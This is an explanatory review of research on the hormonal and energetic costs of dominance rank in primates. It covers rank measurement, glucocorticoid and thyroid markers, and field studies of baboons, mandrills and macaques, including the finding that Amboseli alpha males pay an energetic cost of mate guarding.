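# The physiological and energetic costs of high rank in primates and humans

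## What rank is and how its costs are measured

Many animals that live in groups form dominance hierarchies, in which some individuals regularly give way to others. An individual's position in the hierarchy is its dominance rank, and the top position is called rank 1, or alpha. High-ranking animals usually get first access to food and water, safer places to feed and sleep, and more support from companions. Biologists have therefore generally expected high rank to be associated with good health and a long life, as Muller, Enigk and colleagues note in *Aggression, glucocorticoids, and the chronic costs of status competition* (2021), a paper on wild chimpanzees.

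Females mostly get the expected benefits of high rank. Across a wide range of vertebrates, dominant females outlive subordinate ones, but dominant males have no consistent advantage in lifespan and carry more parasites than subordinate males. This puzzle is clearest in the baboons of the Amboseli basin in Kenya. *Life at the Top* (Gesquiere et al., 2011) reports that alpha males there had higher levels of glucocorticoids than males ranked 2 to 8, and about the same levels as males ranked 9 to 14. Glucocorticoids are hormones, chiefly cortisol in primates, that release stored energy when the body meets a challenge.

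A hormone level measured in feces does not by itself show that rank has a cost. Researchers also need a reliable rank order and a way to distinguish an animal that is short of energy from one that is under threat.

### Working out a rank order

*A comparison of dominance rank metrics reveals multiple competitive landscapes* (Levy, Zipple and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure at Amboseli, where researchers have followed known individuals almost daily since 1971. Observers record encounters between two animals of the same sex. An animal wins if it displaces the other, or if it gives only aggressive or neutral gestures while its opponent gives only submissive ones. If both threaten, neither wins. Each month the researchers enter the results in a matrix and reorder the animals to leave as few wins as possible below the diagonal, where lower-placed animals' wins over higher-placed ones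 appear.

Suppose four males, A to D, produce these results in a month:

| Winner | over A | over B | over C | over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

In the order A, B, C, D, only two wins lie below the diagonal, B's over A and D's over C. Placing D above C would raise the count to six, because C's five wins over D would then fall below the diagonal. No order has fewer than two wins below the diagonal, so A is rank 1 and D is rank 4.

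Primatologists call a win by the lower-ranked animal a reversal. Some use the share of contests that are reversals to judge a hierarchy's stability, or how much the rank order stays the same over time. Gesquiere and colleagues (2011) instead called a month stable if the same males held the top three ranks in the months before and after. A group could be stable by one measure and unstable by the other, which matters when studies disagree about the effects of instability.

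The plain numbers 1 to 4 are ordinal ranks. Proportional rank is the share of the other animals that an individual outranks:

proportional rank = 1 − (ordinal rank − 1) / (number of animals − 1)

A to D therefore have proportional ranks of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Ordinal and proportional rank carry the same information as long as group size stays constant, but not when it changes. In an example from Levy and colleagues, four newcomers join a group of five males and all enter at the bottom. The male who was fifth of five is still fifth, but his proportional rank rises from 0 to 0.5.

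The better measure of rank depends on what an animal is competing for. Even in a large group, no more than one or two female baboons are likely to be fertile on any given day, so males in effect queue to mate. Ordinal rank, a male's place in that queue, is therefore the better guide to competition for mates. For food, the share of rivals he outranks is the better guide, because a bigger group ranges over more ground. Levy and colleagues re-ran earlier Amboseli analyses of 20 traits with both measures, and one measure predicted clearly better than the other for 15 of them. Ordinal rank was the better predictor for male traits, while female traits split evenly between the two measures.

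Researchers often make the cruder choice of pooling animals into "high" and "low" ranks, which can hide an alpha effect. Gesquiere warned against this because, among the Amboseli males, glucocorticoids rose steadily from rank 2 downwards and only the alpha broke the pattern. Averaging him with the next few males would hide that difference. *Testing the Challenge Hypothesis in Stumptail Macaque Males* (Cerda-Molina, Borráz-León and colleagues, 2023) grouped the alpha with the second-ranking male. This was sensible with only seven males to study, but it means the results cannot reveal a cost specific to the alpha.

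### The stress response

A threat activates two systems in the body (MacLeod, English and colleagues, 2023, *Stress in the social context*). The faster one works within seconds. Nerves stimulate the core of the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, to release adrenaline and noradrenaline. The heart and breathing speed up, and more blood flows to the muscles.

The slower system, which most studies of rank measure, takes minutes to hours. It begins in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, which releases corticotropin-releasing factor. This causes the pituitary gland just below to release a second hormone, adrenocorticotropic hormone, into the blood. That hormone causes the adrenal cortex, the outer layer of the adrenal glands, to release glucocorticoids. These raise blood glucose, limit its storage and draw fatty acids out of body fat, so that fuel goes to the muscles.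 Glucocorticoids also damp down both systems, which helps return the body to its resting state.

This trade-off benefits an animal that is fighting or fleeing a predator. But when threats last, or come so often that glucocorticoid levels never properly fall, the same effects can damage the arteries, waste muscle and weaken the immune system. Even at much lower levels of stress, as Muller and colleagues explain, every stress response uses energy that the animal could have used to maintain its body.

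Sapolsky (2021), in *Glucocorticoids, the evolution of the stress-response, and the primate predicament*, treats this as a trade-off that differs among species. In the extreme case, Pacific salmon migrating upriver secrete so many glucocorticoids that the hormones severely damage the gut and immune system and kill the fish soon after spawning. Removing the adrenal glands during the migration prevents this programmed death. Because salmon breed only once, surviving after spawning has little evolutionary benefit for them, whereas baboons and chimpanzees can breed for years, which gives overexposure much longer to harm them.

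It is unclear how often wild primates reach harmful glucocorticoid levels. Sapolsky, who has studied wild baboons for decades, judged in 2021 that there was minimal direct evidence, though plenty of indirect evidence, that chronic glucocorticoid exposure shortens life or reduces fitness in wild primates. Muller and colleagues, writing in the same month, were more confident. They cited four field studies, on two species of lemur, vervet monkeys and female baboons, in which animals with higher glucocorticoids survived less well. These are correlations, and illness or hunger may both raise an animal's glucocorticoids and reduce its chance of survival. Muller and colleagues also cited firmer evidence from a meta-analysis of experiments, not confined to primates, in which artificially raising glucocorticoids reduced survival. The effect was larger the longer researchers followed the animals.

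High glucocorticoid readings can also have more ordinary causes. In species active by day, glucocorticoids peak in the early morning, after the overnight fast, even when nothing is wrong. Capturing an animal to take its blood raises the level too, which is one reason field researchers prefer urine and droppings (Behringer and Deschner 2017, *Non-invasive monitoring of physiological markers in primates*). Droppings also average out the daily swings.

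Hormone readings from urine need to be corrected for how dilute the sample is, and the usual correction can mislead. Many laboratories divide the reading by the amount of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A lightly muscled adolescent makes less creatinine than a full-grown male, so his corrected reading comes out too high. If the adolescents in a group are also its low-ranking males, the correction can hide a real cost of high rank.

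### Telling an energy shortage from a social threat

The bigger difficulty is that the adrenal glands respond in much the same way to different kinds of stressor. In Duke Today's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025), Susan Alberts, a Duke University biologist who studies the Amboseli baboons, said the response starts when a person runs a marathon and also when they walk into a tense meeting with the boss. The marathon is an energetic stressor, a demand that uses up energy or cuts food intake. The meeting is a psychosocial stressor, a social threat or uncertainty that sets off the response before any physical harm. A high-ranking male baboon can easily face both kinds in one afternoon, and researchers cannot tell them apart from his glucocorticoid level alone.

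Gesquiere, Adjangba and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic costs of social dominance in wild male baboons*, got around this problem by measuring a second hormone. Triiodothyronine (T3), the more active of the two main thyroid hormones, raises the rate at which the body uses energy. *The ecological function of thyroid hormones* (Zwahlen, Gairin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in mammals these hormones usually fall when energy is scarce, which reduces the body's energy use, and rise when energy is abundant. Psychosocial stressors have little effect on them. High glucocorticoids therefore suggest an energy shortage if T3 is low and a social threat if T3 is normal. By this test, the Amboseli alphas were short of energy.

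The separation is imperfect because the stress response in mammals can also lower thyroid hormones, partly because glucocorticoids interfere with the conversion of T4, the main product of the thyroid gland, into T3. Behringer, Deimel and colleagues (2018), in *Applications for non-invasive thyroid hormone measurements in mammalian ecology, growth, and maintenance*, think this effect is short-lived, since it faded after three days when researchers administered glucocorticoids. If they are right, a T3 deficit that lasts for months is fairly good evidence of an energy problem, but a single low reading may only reflect short-term stress.

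They also describe a study of sport horses in which the two causes were hard to separate. Transport raised cortisol in all the horses but lowered thyroid hormones only in the inexperienced ones. The inexperienced horses had also refused to eat, so either fear or lack of food could have caused the drop. A study of wild killer whales used the same hormones to separate the causes more successfully. The thyroid hormone T3 followed the supply of prey over the long term, and the researchers concluded that food affected the whales more than human traffic did.

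Urinary C-peptide provides a separate measure of energy balance. The body makes insulin by splitting proinsulin, which yields one molecule of C-peptide for every molecule of insulin. A fixed proportion of the C-peptide passes into the urine, so its level there reflects insulin production, and low values indicate poor energy balance. *Urinary C-Peptide of Insulin as a Non-Invasive Marker of Nutritional Status* describes feeding experiments on macaques and bonobos in which urinary C-peptide fell while the animals were on a restricted diet and rose again when they ate more.

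C-peptide is a noisier measure of energy balance in the wild. *Integrated behavioral and metabolically flexible responses of wild orangutans* reports no relationship between C-peptide and fruit availability over seven years in a peatland forest. Earlier orangutan studies had found one, but in forests where fruit is very abundant at times and then scarce for long periods. C-peptide probably reflects large changes in energy balance better than small ones.

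Lost feeding time is a reason to look for an energy deficit, but the deficit has to be measured separately. *Mate-guarding constrains feeding activity but not energetic status*, a study of wild long-tailed macaques, shows why. Mate-guarding means staying close to a fertile female for hours or days to keep other males away (in baboons, primatologists also call it a consortship). The male macaques that did this fed less, but the researchers found no energetic cost.

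### Who should be more stressed?

Early researchers expected low rank to be more stressful than high rank. According to the stress of subordination hypothesis, low-ranking animals get worse food, an energetic stressor, and have little control over what others do to them, a psychosocial stressor. Their glucocorticoid levels should therefore be high most of the time.

The costs of dominance hypothesis instead predicts chronically raised glucocorticoids in high-ranking animals wherever winning and keeping rank takes a lot of energy. Fighting does not always explain the raised levels. In grey wolves, dominants of both sexes had higher glucocorticoids than subordinates without being any more aggressive.

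In 2015, Sonia Cavigelli and Michael Caruso proposed a compromise in which dominant animals have sharp peaks during contests and then return to a low baseline, while subordinates have smaller peaks on top of a constantly high baseline. Muller and colleagues call this the "acute costs of dominance, chronic stress of subordination" hypothesis. If it is correct, an alpha's high readings may do him little harm, because the damage comes from long exposure.

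This compromise is hard to distinguish from the costs of dominance hypothesis because, under both, an alpha sampled during a contest over a female should have high levels. They differ in how his level on quiet days should compare with that of his subordinates on quiet days, and few field projects have records long enough to show this. The compromise has limited support from female ring-tailed lemurs, whose breeding season lasts only one to three weeks a year. It looks less promising for male baboons and chimpanzees. Their females can become fertile in any month, so a top male has no non-breeding season in which to recover, and a long run of "acute" peaks may amount to chronic exposure.

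None of the three predictions holds for all primates. *The Monkey Puzzle*, a systematic review, reports a comparison of ten primate species in which the ratio of subordinates' cortisol to dominants' varied too much for a general rule. Behringer and Deschner, however, cite a meta-analysis in which subordinates had higher cortisol than dominants where they met stressors more often and had fewer chances of support from kin and other companions. More than 60 studies have examined the relationship between rank and glucocorticoids in wild primates, and where they find a difference, dominant females usually have lower levels than subordinate females, while dominant males usually have higher levels than subordinate males.

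The challenge hypothesis, which John Wingfield and colleagues first developed for birds, holds that testosterone rises when males face competition, especially over mates or during social upheaval, and otherwise stays lower. The proposed reason is that testosterone helps a male compete but can suppress immunity and raise mortality over long periods. The evidence is mixed. Cerda-Molina and colleagues found that testosterone and glucocorticoids both rose in stumptail macaques during periods of mating, but only in high- and middle-ranking males, and neither hormone predicted how aggressive males were to one another.

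### Costs and bounds

A cost is whatever an individual loses by seeking or holding rank, such as energy, health or years of life. A bound is anything that limits how much status an individual seeks, gains or keeps. A cost need not be a bound. Natural selection favours males who leave more descendants, and a long life matters only to the extent that it helps them do so. A male who exhausts himself in two years at the top, fathers many young and dies early has borne a heavy cost, but it may never have held him back. The cost becomes a bound only if it changes what he does or how long he can keep doing it. Muller and colleagues suspect that something like this happens in chimpanzees, with years of high glucocorticoids making it harder to hold top rank later in life.

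Restraint can also occur where no cost has been found. Alpha long-tailed macaques sometimes leave a female unguarded even when she is the only fertile one in the group, although researchers found no energetic cost of guarding. One possibility they raise is that the alpha is conceding some matings to other males.

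## Olive baboons: top males' stress in stable and unstable years

Much of the evidence that low rank is more stressful than high rank comes from one field study. Robert Sapolsky began observing wild olive baboons in the Kenyan part of the Serengeti ecosystem in the late 1970s and returned year after year. The baboons live in troops of 50 to 200 and have few predators. Sapolsky said in Scientific American's *Stress Management Tips from the Serengeti* that they need only three hours a day to feed themselves, which leaves them plenty of time to cause each other stress.

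Because these baboons find food easily and rarely go hungry, a difference in cortisol between high- and low-ranking males probably comes from their social lives rather than their diet. For the same reason, the results may not hold for baboons in harsher places, such as the Amboseli alphas who ran short of energy.

### Darting and sampling

Sapolsky measured cortisol in blood, so he had to catch the baboons without alarming them first. InThinking's teaching summary, *Sapolsky (1990, 2005)*, describes his method. He fired a syringe of phencyclidine, an anaesthetic, from a blowgun and took blood within a few minutes, before the darting could raise the animal's cortisol. He darted at the same time each day because cortisol follows a daily cycle. According to Dixon, in *Key Study*, he also avoided males that were ill or had just fought or mated, and darted each male when it was relaxed and not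 expecting it.

These precautions let him measure basal cortisol, the level in an animal at rest. Most later studies used droppings, which contain hormone from both quiet hours and fights. A male who fights often but recovers quickly could therefore have low basal cortisol but high levels in his droppings.

Sapolsky sampled mostly males because about 80 percent of the females were pregnant or nursing at any one time, which made it inappropriate to anaesthetise them.

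The early work covered seven yearly seasons of three months each. As Gesquiere describes it, Sapolsky ranked the males each season and counted a season as unstable when a high proportion of contests were reversals, or wins by the lower-ranking male. Only one of the seven seasons was unstable.

### The stable years and 1981

In stable seasons, high-ranking males had lower basal cortisol than low-ranking males. *Styles of male social behavior and their endocrine correlates among low-ranking baboons* (1997) reports that low-ranking males' glucocorticoids rose less in response to a stressor and that their testosterone fell promptly. Researchers interpreted this combination as a sign of chronic stress. According to InThinking, Sapolsky linked high cortisol to high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diseased arteries in low-ranking males.

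In the unstable season of 1981, Dixon recounts, six males formed an alliance and unseated the highest-ranking male. The alliance then broke down as all six fought one another for the top position. During the upheaval, these dominant males lost the advantage of high rank, and their cortisol levels were as high as those of subordinates, but no higher.

Gesquiere reports that Sapolsky, in a later paper from 1992, found high glucocorticoids in males who often lost to rivals ranked just below them. This suggests that the threat of losing rank matters, although a male who is often challenged probably also spends more energy fighting. Sapolsky did not have the thyroid measurements that could have helped separate the two causes.

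A drought in 1984 provides better evidence about the cause of the subordinates' stress. The baboons' food supply fell by 75 percent, and they spent much more time looking for food. They kept their body weight, but aggression fell by 78 percent. The subordinates' cortisol also fell, and the gap between high- and low-ranking males was the smallest of the six years Dixon shows. If poor food had been the main reason for the subordinates' high cortisol, the drought should have raised it further. The simplest explanation is that in ordinary years the subordinates were stressed because other males harassed them, and that the drought left those males too busy to do it. However, this is a single year, and other things may have changed along with the food supply.

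### Rank or style of behaviour

The cortisol advantage also varied among dominant males. Sapolsky and Ray (1989), in *Styles of dominance and their endocrine correlates among wild olive baboons*, compared the effect of being dominant with the effect of behaving in particular ways while dominant, and found low cortisol only in dominant males with certain styles of behaviour.

Dixon lists five such traits from Sapolsky's 1990 paper:

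- spending time with infants, and with females outside mating
- telling a rival's real threat from harmless behaviour
- starting the fight when a rival does pose a threat, and usually winning it
- behaving differently after a win than after a defeat
- attacking a bystander after losing a fight

Dominant males with none of these traits had cortisol as high as subordinates'. Cortisol differed more between dominant males with and without the traits than between dominant and subordinate males.

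This weakens the claim that rank itself protects a male. Suppose half the dominant males in a troop have the same cortisol as subordinates and the other half have much less. The dominant males' average will then be lower than the subordinates', even though half of the dominant males gained nothing from their rank. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that dominance reduces stress.

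Ray and Sapolsky (1992), in *Styles of Male Social Behavior and Their Endocrine Correlates*, later identified three clusters of behaviour among high-ranking males, each associated with low basal cortisol. The first was friendliness towards infants and towards females not in heat. The second was skill at distinguishing serious threats from mild ones. The third was intense involvement in consortships, including frequent copulation and grooming. The clusters were independent, so a male could be friendly without being good at judging threats.

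The consortship cluster surprisingly included giving up feeding. The males whose feeding suffered most during consortships tended to have the lowest basal cortisol and the smallest cortisol responses to stress. If lost meals were a serious burden for these baboons, the opposite would be more likely. Food may have been so plentiful that a male could easily make up for a missed day, or perhaps only males in very good condition guarded females so intensely.

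The same uncertainty about cause applies to the other styles. Grooming and good judgement may lower a male's cortisol, or a male with naturally low cortisol may find it easier to be friendly and to ignore harmless rivals. InThinking raises the possibility that males who cope well with stress are more likely to reach the top. Researchers have since randomly assigned people to stable or unstable positions in the laboratory, but nobody can do this with wild baboons.

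High rank may still help indirectly by making the less stressful styles possible, though it does not guarantee that a male adopts them. A low-ranking male has few chances to guard a fertile female, and he would be unwise to start fights with most of his rivals.

The findings on styles also complicate the comparison between stable years and 1981. Some of the top males after the coup were new, and males who join a coalition against an alpha may differ in temperament from males who hold high rank quietly for years. Part of the rise in dominant males' cortisol could therefore have come from a change in which males were dominant.

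One case suggests that a male who causes an upheaval can show signs of strain himself. Alberts, Sapolsky and Altmann (1992), in *Behavioral, endocrine, and immunological correlates of immigration by an aggressive male*, describe a baboon who moved into a new group. He had high basal cortisol and a low count of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell that fights infection. His testosterone was three times the average for adult males. Since this was only one animal, his hormones may have been unusual before he arrived.

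### Chacma baboons

Researchers have also tested whether instability changes the relationship between rank and stress in other species. For *Correlates of stress in free-ranging male chacma baboons, Papio hamadryas ursinus* (2005), Bergman, Beehner and colleagues collected 482 droppings from 13 males over 14 months. They counted changes in the male hierarchy as instability and recorded three: a newcomer took over the alpha position, a resident male rose to alpha, and a young male born in the group rose in rank.

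Glucocorticoids rose in all the males during these upheavals, and males fought each other more. Low-ranking males had higher levels than high-ranking males in stable periods, but this reversed in unstable ones. Chacma males have a lot to lose when the rank order changes, because a few males do most of the mating and males often kill infants.

The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it may sound. Gesquiere notes that the mandrill study, but not the similar chacma study, found a significant relationship between rank and glucocorticoids when stable and unstable periods were analyzed separately. In the chacma study, the relationship differed between stable and unstable periods, but 13 males were apparently too few to establish what it was in either.

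Bergman and colleagues also found that a male chacma baboon's glucocorticoids rose temporarily when he entered a consortship. This may be compatible with the low cortisol of the olive baboons who guarded females most intensely, since a male's level could rise briefly while he guards a female and still be low at rest. Sapolsky avoided sampling males who had just mated, whereas the chacma droppings included hormone released during the consortship.

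### Mandrills

Mandrills, large forest monkeys related to baboons, show the clearest reversal. In *Stress, social behaviour, and secondary sexual traits in a male primate*, Setchell, Smith and colleagues (2010) collected 317 droppings from 16 adult males over 13 months. The animals lived in two forest enclosures in Gabon, where keepers fed them daily. Setchell and colleagues called a month unstable if the alpha male changed during that month or the one before.

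The alpha male changed three times across the two enclosures. In the first, the alpha died, probably after falling out of a tree, and the second-ranking male took his place for 40 days until a third male injured and deposed him. In the other enclosure, one male had been alpha for eight years when a male from the first enclosure jumped in and overthrew him. The top position was worth fighting for because alphas in this colony fathered between 33 and 100 percent of the young in a breeding season.

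Setchell and colleagues estimated that in stable months, the logarithm of cortisol was 0.031 higher with each step down the rank order, so subordinates had higher levels. In unstable months, it was 0.039 lower with each step down, so dominant males had higher levels. These patterns cancelled out over the whole study, and a male's average rank had almost no correlation with his average cortisol (0.009, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

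Mating may explain part of the reversal. Dominant males had higher cortisol than subordinates when fertile females were present, but not when they were absent, and the upheaval in the first enclosure took place during the mating season. Setchell and colleagues included both factors in their statistical model, and the effect of instability remained. But with three changes of alpha, a model can only partly separate the two. In the second enclosure, contraceptive implants had also left few females able to breed, which probably intensified competition for them.

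Daily feeding makes a general food shortage an unlikely cause. Mandrill males who guard females still lose weight over the mating season, so energy loss could play a part. Setchell and colleagues did not measure aggression, so they could not tell whether dominant males were reacting to uncertainty about their rank or to the physical effort of defending it.

Males with higher cortisol carried more kinds of gut parasite. Cortisol may have weakened their immune systems, or the parasites may have raised their cortisol.

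Setchell and colleagues cite Sapolsky's olive baboons as an earlier example of the same reversal, in which instability makes high rank more stressful than low rank. Gesquiere and Dixon, however, say that the dominant males only lost their advantage, meaning that instability made high rank as stressful as low rank.

### Rhesus macaques

Rhesus macaques show a third pattern. In 2013, James Higham and colleagues reported no relationship between rank and glucocorticoids during a stable period or the mating season, but during an unstable period, high-ranking males had higher levels than low-ranking males. Instability therefore created a difference between ranks instead of reversing an existing one.

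In a later study of the same species, *Alpha male status and availability of conceptive females*, Milich, Georgiev and colleagues (2018) compared the three highest-ranking males in each of nine groups during the mating season. Alphas had higher glucocorticoids than the other two, and the stability of the hierarchy had no significant effect. *Age negatively impacts reproduction in high-ranking male rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago*, which covers 21 top males from nine groups on the same Puerto Rican island, classifies five of the groups as unstable because their top males changed rank.

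Nine groups are better than one or two, but a study of top males cannot show whether instability changes the difference between the top and bottom of a hierarchy, which the baboon and mandrill studies tested. The two rhesus results could therefore both be right. An alpha may be more stressed than his nearest rivals at all times, while high-ranking males as a group are more stressed than low-ranking ones only during upheavals.

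### How few upheavals there were

The case for a reversal depends on very few events. Sapolsky observed one unstable season, and the chacma and mandrill studies covered three upheavals each. Hundreds of droppings do not make up for this, because all the males in a group go through the same upheaval, and anything else happening at the time, such as a mating season or an outbreak of disease, affects all their samples too. The 317 mandrill droppings give good estimates of cortisol during three particular changes of alpha, but they are much weaker evidence about changes of alpha in general.

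Sapolsky observed the baboons for seven three-month seasons, a total of 21 months in seven years. He would have missed a takeover in any other month, so a troop that looked settled might have been recovering from one. He also grouped males as high- or low-ranking, which could hide an effect specific to alpha males.

The effect of instability also varies by species. In bearded capuchins, a South American monkey, Mendonça-Furtado and colleagues found in 2014 that dominant males had higher glucocorticoids than subordinates in both stable and unstable periods. In nine years of data on the Amboseli baboons, close relatives of the olive baboons Sapolsky studied, Gesquiere found that the relationship between rank and glucocorticoids did not depend on whether the hierarchy was stable.

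## Amboseli baboons: the hormones and energy balance of alpha males

In 2011, Laurence Gesquiere and colleagues found that alpha males at Amboseli, unlike other high-ranking males, had unusually high glucocorticoids in both stable and unstable months. They suggested a cause, but when they measured a second hormone in 2025, part of their suggestion turned out to be wrong.

### How large the alpha effect is

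The 2011 study covered 125 adult males in five groups of yellow baboons over nine years. Gesquiere averaged the readings from 4,543 hormone samples by male and month, which gave 2,432 monthly values, or about 19 per male. The study covered many more males and months than the chacma and mandrill studies, so one unusual takeover is very unlikely to have produced the result.

Gesquiere then used a statistical model to estimate how much each of several factors added to the logarithm of a male's glucocorticoid level. The factors included his rank and age, the season, and whether the hierarchy was stable that month. The model also had a separate term for being alpha. Without it, the model would have fitted one straight line through all the ranks, and the alphas' high levels would have made that line flatter than the trend among the other males.

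Each step down the rank order added 0.0043 to the logarithm. Alpha status added 0.0437, about ten times as much. Those two numbers are enough to compare males of different ranks, with everything else equal:

| Rank | From rank (0.0043 × rank) | From alpha status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (alpha) | 0.0043 | 0.0437 | 0.0480 |
| 2 (beta) | 0.0086 | 0 | 0.0086 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0 | 0.0344 |
| 11 | 0.0473 | 0 | 0.0473 |
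| 14 | 0.0602 | 0 | 0.0602 |

The alpha's predicted level is almost the same as that of the male ranked 11th. The rank of 11 is approximate because both estimates behind it are uncertain. The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.014 for alpha status and 0.002 for one step in rank. The result still agrees with the simpler comparison, in which alphas resembled males ranked 9 to 14.

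The effect is modest. The published table does not give the base of the logarithm, so an increase of 0.0437 could mean about 4.5 percent more hormone if the logarithms are natural or about 11 percent if they are base 10.

Instability, defined as a change among the top three males in an adjacent month, added 0.0182, about as much as falling four ranks. Gesquiere found no sign that the increase was larger for males near the top. The dry season had a slightly larger effect, adding 0.0239 compared with the wet season. An alpha in a stable month (0.0480) has a higher predicted level than a beta in an unstable one (0.0086 + 0.0182 = 0.0268). In Princeton University's *High social rank comes at a price, researchers find* (2011), Gesquiere said an important insight was that the costs of the top position may persist in both stable and unstable periods.

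### Whether alphas are simply different animals

A male who becomes alpha may always have had high glucocorticoids. This possibility was a serious problem for the olive baboon studies, in which a male's style of behaviour mattered more than his rank. Gesquiere had enough data to compare the same males at different ranks. Thirty-eight males had been alpha in some months and beta in others, and their glucocorticoids were higher when they were alpha.

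Gesquiere also compared the alpha with the beta in the same group in the same month, in 221 cases, and the alpha again had higher levels. Both males in each pair had the same weather, food supply and exposure to disease outbreaks, so these cannot easily explain the difference. Fixed differences in temperament are no longer a good explanation either, though a male could still be in a different physical condition when he is alpha than when he is beta.

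The difference between alphas and betas was about the same in stable and unstable months. When the two kinds of months were analyzed separately, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in each, probably because each analysis included fewer males and months.

Testosterone rose steadily with rank, but alphas had no more of it than betas. Levels did not change when the hierarchy was unstable, which does not fit the expectation that high-ranking males have extra testosterone mainly during upheavals. Gesquiere had expected alphas to have more than betas, since fighting and mating usually go with higher levels, and suggested that the alphas' glucocorticoids may have been suppressing it.

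### Looking for the cause in 2011

Alpha and beta males live similar lives in many ways. Between them they do most of the mating and father most of the young. Gesquiere therefore looked for behavioural differences that could explain why their hormones differ.

Neither challenges from lower-ranking males nor a lack of grooming seems to explain why alphas at Amboseli had higher glucocorticoids than betas. Sapolsky had found high glucocorticoids in olive baboons who often lost to males ranked just below them, but in 29 pairs of alphas and betas at Amboseli, both received such challenges at similar rates. Grooming can reduce the response to a stressor, but a comparison of 53 pairs found that adult females groomed alphas and betas at similar rates.

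Alphas spent more effort than betas on two activities that use energy. They had 17 percent more agonistic encounters (contests involving aggression or submission) and spent 29 percent more time in consortships, guarding females. Gesquiere concluded that the burden of being alpha was probably largely energetic rather than psychological.

This was a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it was indirect. Twenty-nine pairs are too few to rule out a small difference in challenges, and an alpha may be wary of a rival who never challenges him. Alphas fought more and guarded more, so the comparison could not separate the effects of the two. No one had shown that the alphas were short of energy, either.

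### Measuring T3 in old samples

The thyroid hormone T3 offered a way to check this. Gesquiere, Pugh and colleagues (2018) showed in *Estimation of energetic condition in wild baboons using fecal thyroid hormone determination* that they could measure T3's breakdown products in stored, freeze-dried droppings, so the Amboseli researchers could go back to samples collected years earlier. Pregnant and nursing females had lower T3, possibly because their bodies were saving energy. Low T3 may therefore be a sign of saving energy as well as of lacking food.

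The 2025 study used more than 4,500 samples collected from 204 males between 2004 and 2018, according to AZoLifeSciences' *The Cost of Being King* (2025). The analysis accounted for each male's age, the size of his group, hierarchy stability, rainfall and temperature. The 2011 and 2025 studies sampled the same population, probably in some of the same years, so the 2025 results are not a fully independent check on the earlier ones.

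Gesquiere and colleagues found that alphas had lower T3 than males of other ranks and higher glucocorticoids (6 percent higher, according to Duke Today). That combination suggests a shortage of energy, not just a social threat.

The 6 percent difference is an average that includes days when the alpha had no female to guard. If an alpha guarded a female one day in four and his glucocorticoids rose only on those days, they would have to be 24 percent above other males' levels on guarding days to raise his overall average by 6 percent. The true pattern is probably less uneven, since Gesquiere and colleagues describe the energetic burden as sustained. A long, mild energy deficit would still be a problem. Gesquiere told BBC Wildlife's *Alpha baboons* that alphas have less energy to maintain their bodies, which may help explain why they age faster and die younger than other males.

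### Guarding and fighting

The 2011 paper had named both fighting and guarding as likely drains on the alpha's energy, but the 2025 findings supported only guarding. The more time males spent monopolising fertile females, the higher their glucocorticoids and the lower their T3. How often an alpha threatened or pushed around other males made no difference to either hormone, which Gesquiere called a big surprise. In chimpanzees, by contrast, aggression is a major source of stress and energy use, according to ZME Science.

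Susan Alberts gave Duke Today two possible explanations. The alpha's clashes with other males may be too brief or too mild to affect his hormones. Or an alpha may seldom need to fight once he reaches the top, because he can scare off a rival by raising an eyebrow or showing his fangs. If so, males might use a lot of energy fighting as they rise in rank, and a study of established alphas would miss most of it.

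Guarding and fighting also overlap. BBC Wildlife lists chasing other males away among the tiring parts of guarding, along with staying alert and being unable to eat in peace. Some of the apparent strain of guarding may therefore come from short chases that a male makes only because he has a female with him.

Recorded mate guarding explains only part of the alphas' energetic costs. Alphas may also lose energy in some way that nobody has identified. Alternatively, guarding may be the whole cause, and observers may miss many hours of it because they cannot watch every male all day.

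Males also choose when to guard, so the relationship is only a correlation. Healthy, well-fed males might guard the most, which would make guarding look less demanding than it is, as may have happened among the olive baboons. At Amboseli, the males who guarded more looked worse off despite any such bias, which makes an energetic cost more believable.

### How a consortship interrupts feeding

A guarding male has to follow the female wherever she goes. Alberts described to Duke Today how a male starts to dig up or pry open something good to eat, "but then the female gets up and walks away," and he has to leave it. Baboon consortships can last for days, so he may miss many meals.

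Alberts, Altmann and Wilson (1996), in *Mate guarding constrains foraging activity of male baboons*, had already measured this disruption in yellow baboons. They compared the same males during and outside consortships, and found that males guarding a female had shorter feeding bouts and travelled less far, covering about the same distance as females. Males without a consort, watched at matching times and places, travelled farther.

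The guarding male had in effect adopted the female's daily routine. In primates whose males are much larger than females, females who are not pregnant or nursing usually spend less time feeding than males, because a smaller body needs less food. A male who eats only when his partner does could therefore get too little food even if she gets plenty.

A guarding male feeds in shorter bouts but may not eat less overall, since he could feed more often or choose richer food. Alberts, Altmann and Wilson concluded only that guarding probably reduces energy intake. In olive baboons, one study found that guarding males fed less and another found no reduction. Results for chacma baboons were unclear. None of these studies of other baboons controlled for how much food was available.

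Alberts, Altmann and Wilson also explained why the energy loss would be hard to detect in baboons. In a species with a short mating season, males deplete their reserves over the same few weeks, so researchers can weigh them before and after. Baboons breed all year, so each male loses a little at a time, on different dates from his rivals. Over a lifetime, these small losses could equal or exceed those of a seasonal breeder. This would fit the hormonal evidence, which became clear only with thousands of samples.

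### Low-ranking males

The 2011 and 2025 papers differ on the lowest-ranking males. In the 2011 paper, glucocorticoid levels rose steadily from the beta male down, and Gesquiere suggested that low-ranking males were stressed because they could not get enough food. Bower (2011), in Science News, also cited harassment by higher-ranking males.

The T3 results contradict the suggestion about food. Low-ranking males had higher T3 than high-ranking males other than the alpha, so they seem to have been under less energetic strain. This makes sense if guarding takes a lot of energy, because low-ranking males do little of it. They may eat worse food than the alpha and still have more energy to spare.

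Low-ranking males had about the same glucocorticoid levels as high-ranking males who were not alpha. Gesquiere and colleagues take this as a sign of social stress. If low-ranking males have less of an energy problem, something else must be raising their glucocorticoids to the same level, and threats from stronger males are the most likely cause. AZoLifeSciences gives the effort of avoiding conflicts with dominant males as an example.

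Harassment is a plausible cause of high glucocorticoids in low-ranking males, but T3 and glucocorticoid levels alone cannot confirm it, because illness or parasites could also raise glucocorticoids. The evidence would be stronger if a low-ranking male's glucocorticoids rose after days when others often threatened him, while his T3 stayed the same.

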